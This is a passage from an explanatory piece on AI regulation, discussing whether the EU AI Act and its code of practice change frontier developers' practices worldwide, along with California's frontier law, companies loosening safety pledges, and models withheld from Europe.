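The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress has a similar gap. American and European legislators focused on models that reach customers, but the worst failures in the summer of 2026 happened before models got that far. California sued OpenAI under an older, general law before the EU brought a case to court under its law written for AI.

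### Does European law change what developers do elsewhere?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

Whether this happens probably depends on the kind of rule. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so a rule about training would probably change the model that everyone uses. Security is also hard to limit to Europe, because a thief who steals the model in California gets the same model that Europeans use. A company can much more easily limit a label, a filter or a report to Europe.

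The American signatories have promised to manage risks during development, much of which takes place in the United States. If they keep the promise because of the Act, European law has changed what they do there. But a company could have done the same things for its own reasons, and no public evidence shows which is the case.

California's frontier law may not have been modelled on the EU code, although both require safety frameworks and incident reports and California adopted its law less than three months after the code appeared. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained both duties before the code existed, and California and the EU may both have copied the same companies.

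After the code appeared in July 2025, two companies went against its direction. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing that August, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The AI Office had no enforcement powers yet at either point, so these cases show only that the prospect of enforcement did not stop the companies from loosening their public promises.

Some effects are clearly specific to Europe. Signatories send their model reports and incident reports to the AI Office, and people in other countries don't necessarily see them. In its November questions, the Commission asked specifically where the EU was affected. Companies can also write different documents for different regulators, as Anthropic's separate compliance framework suggests, without changing the underlying model.

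The AI Act had little to do with the clearest recent cases of frontier models being withheld from Europeans, which were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has little power over a model that nobody offers in the EU. Even for models on sale there, the code lets companies remove material from their reports when national security laws require it. The US government could use this exception to keep some test results from EU regulators.

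The Commission is pushing for a global agreement on AI rather than relying on its law to spread by itself. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that it renewed the push after the American midterm elections, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen's reason was that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.
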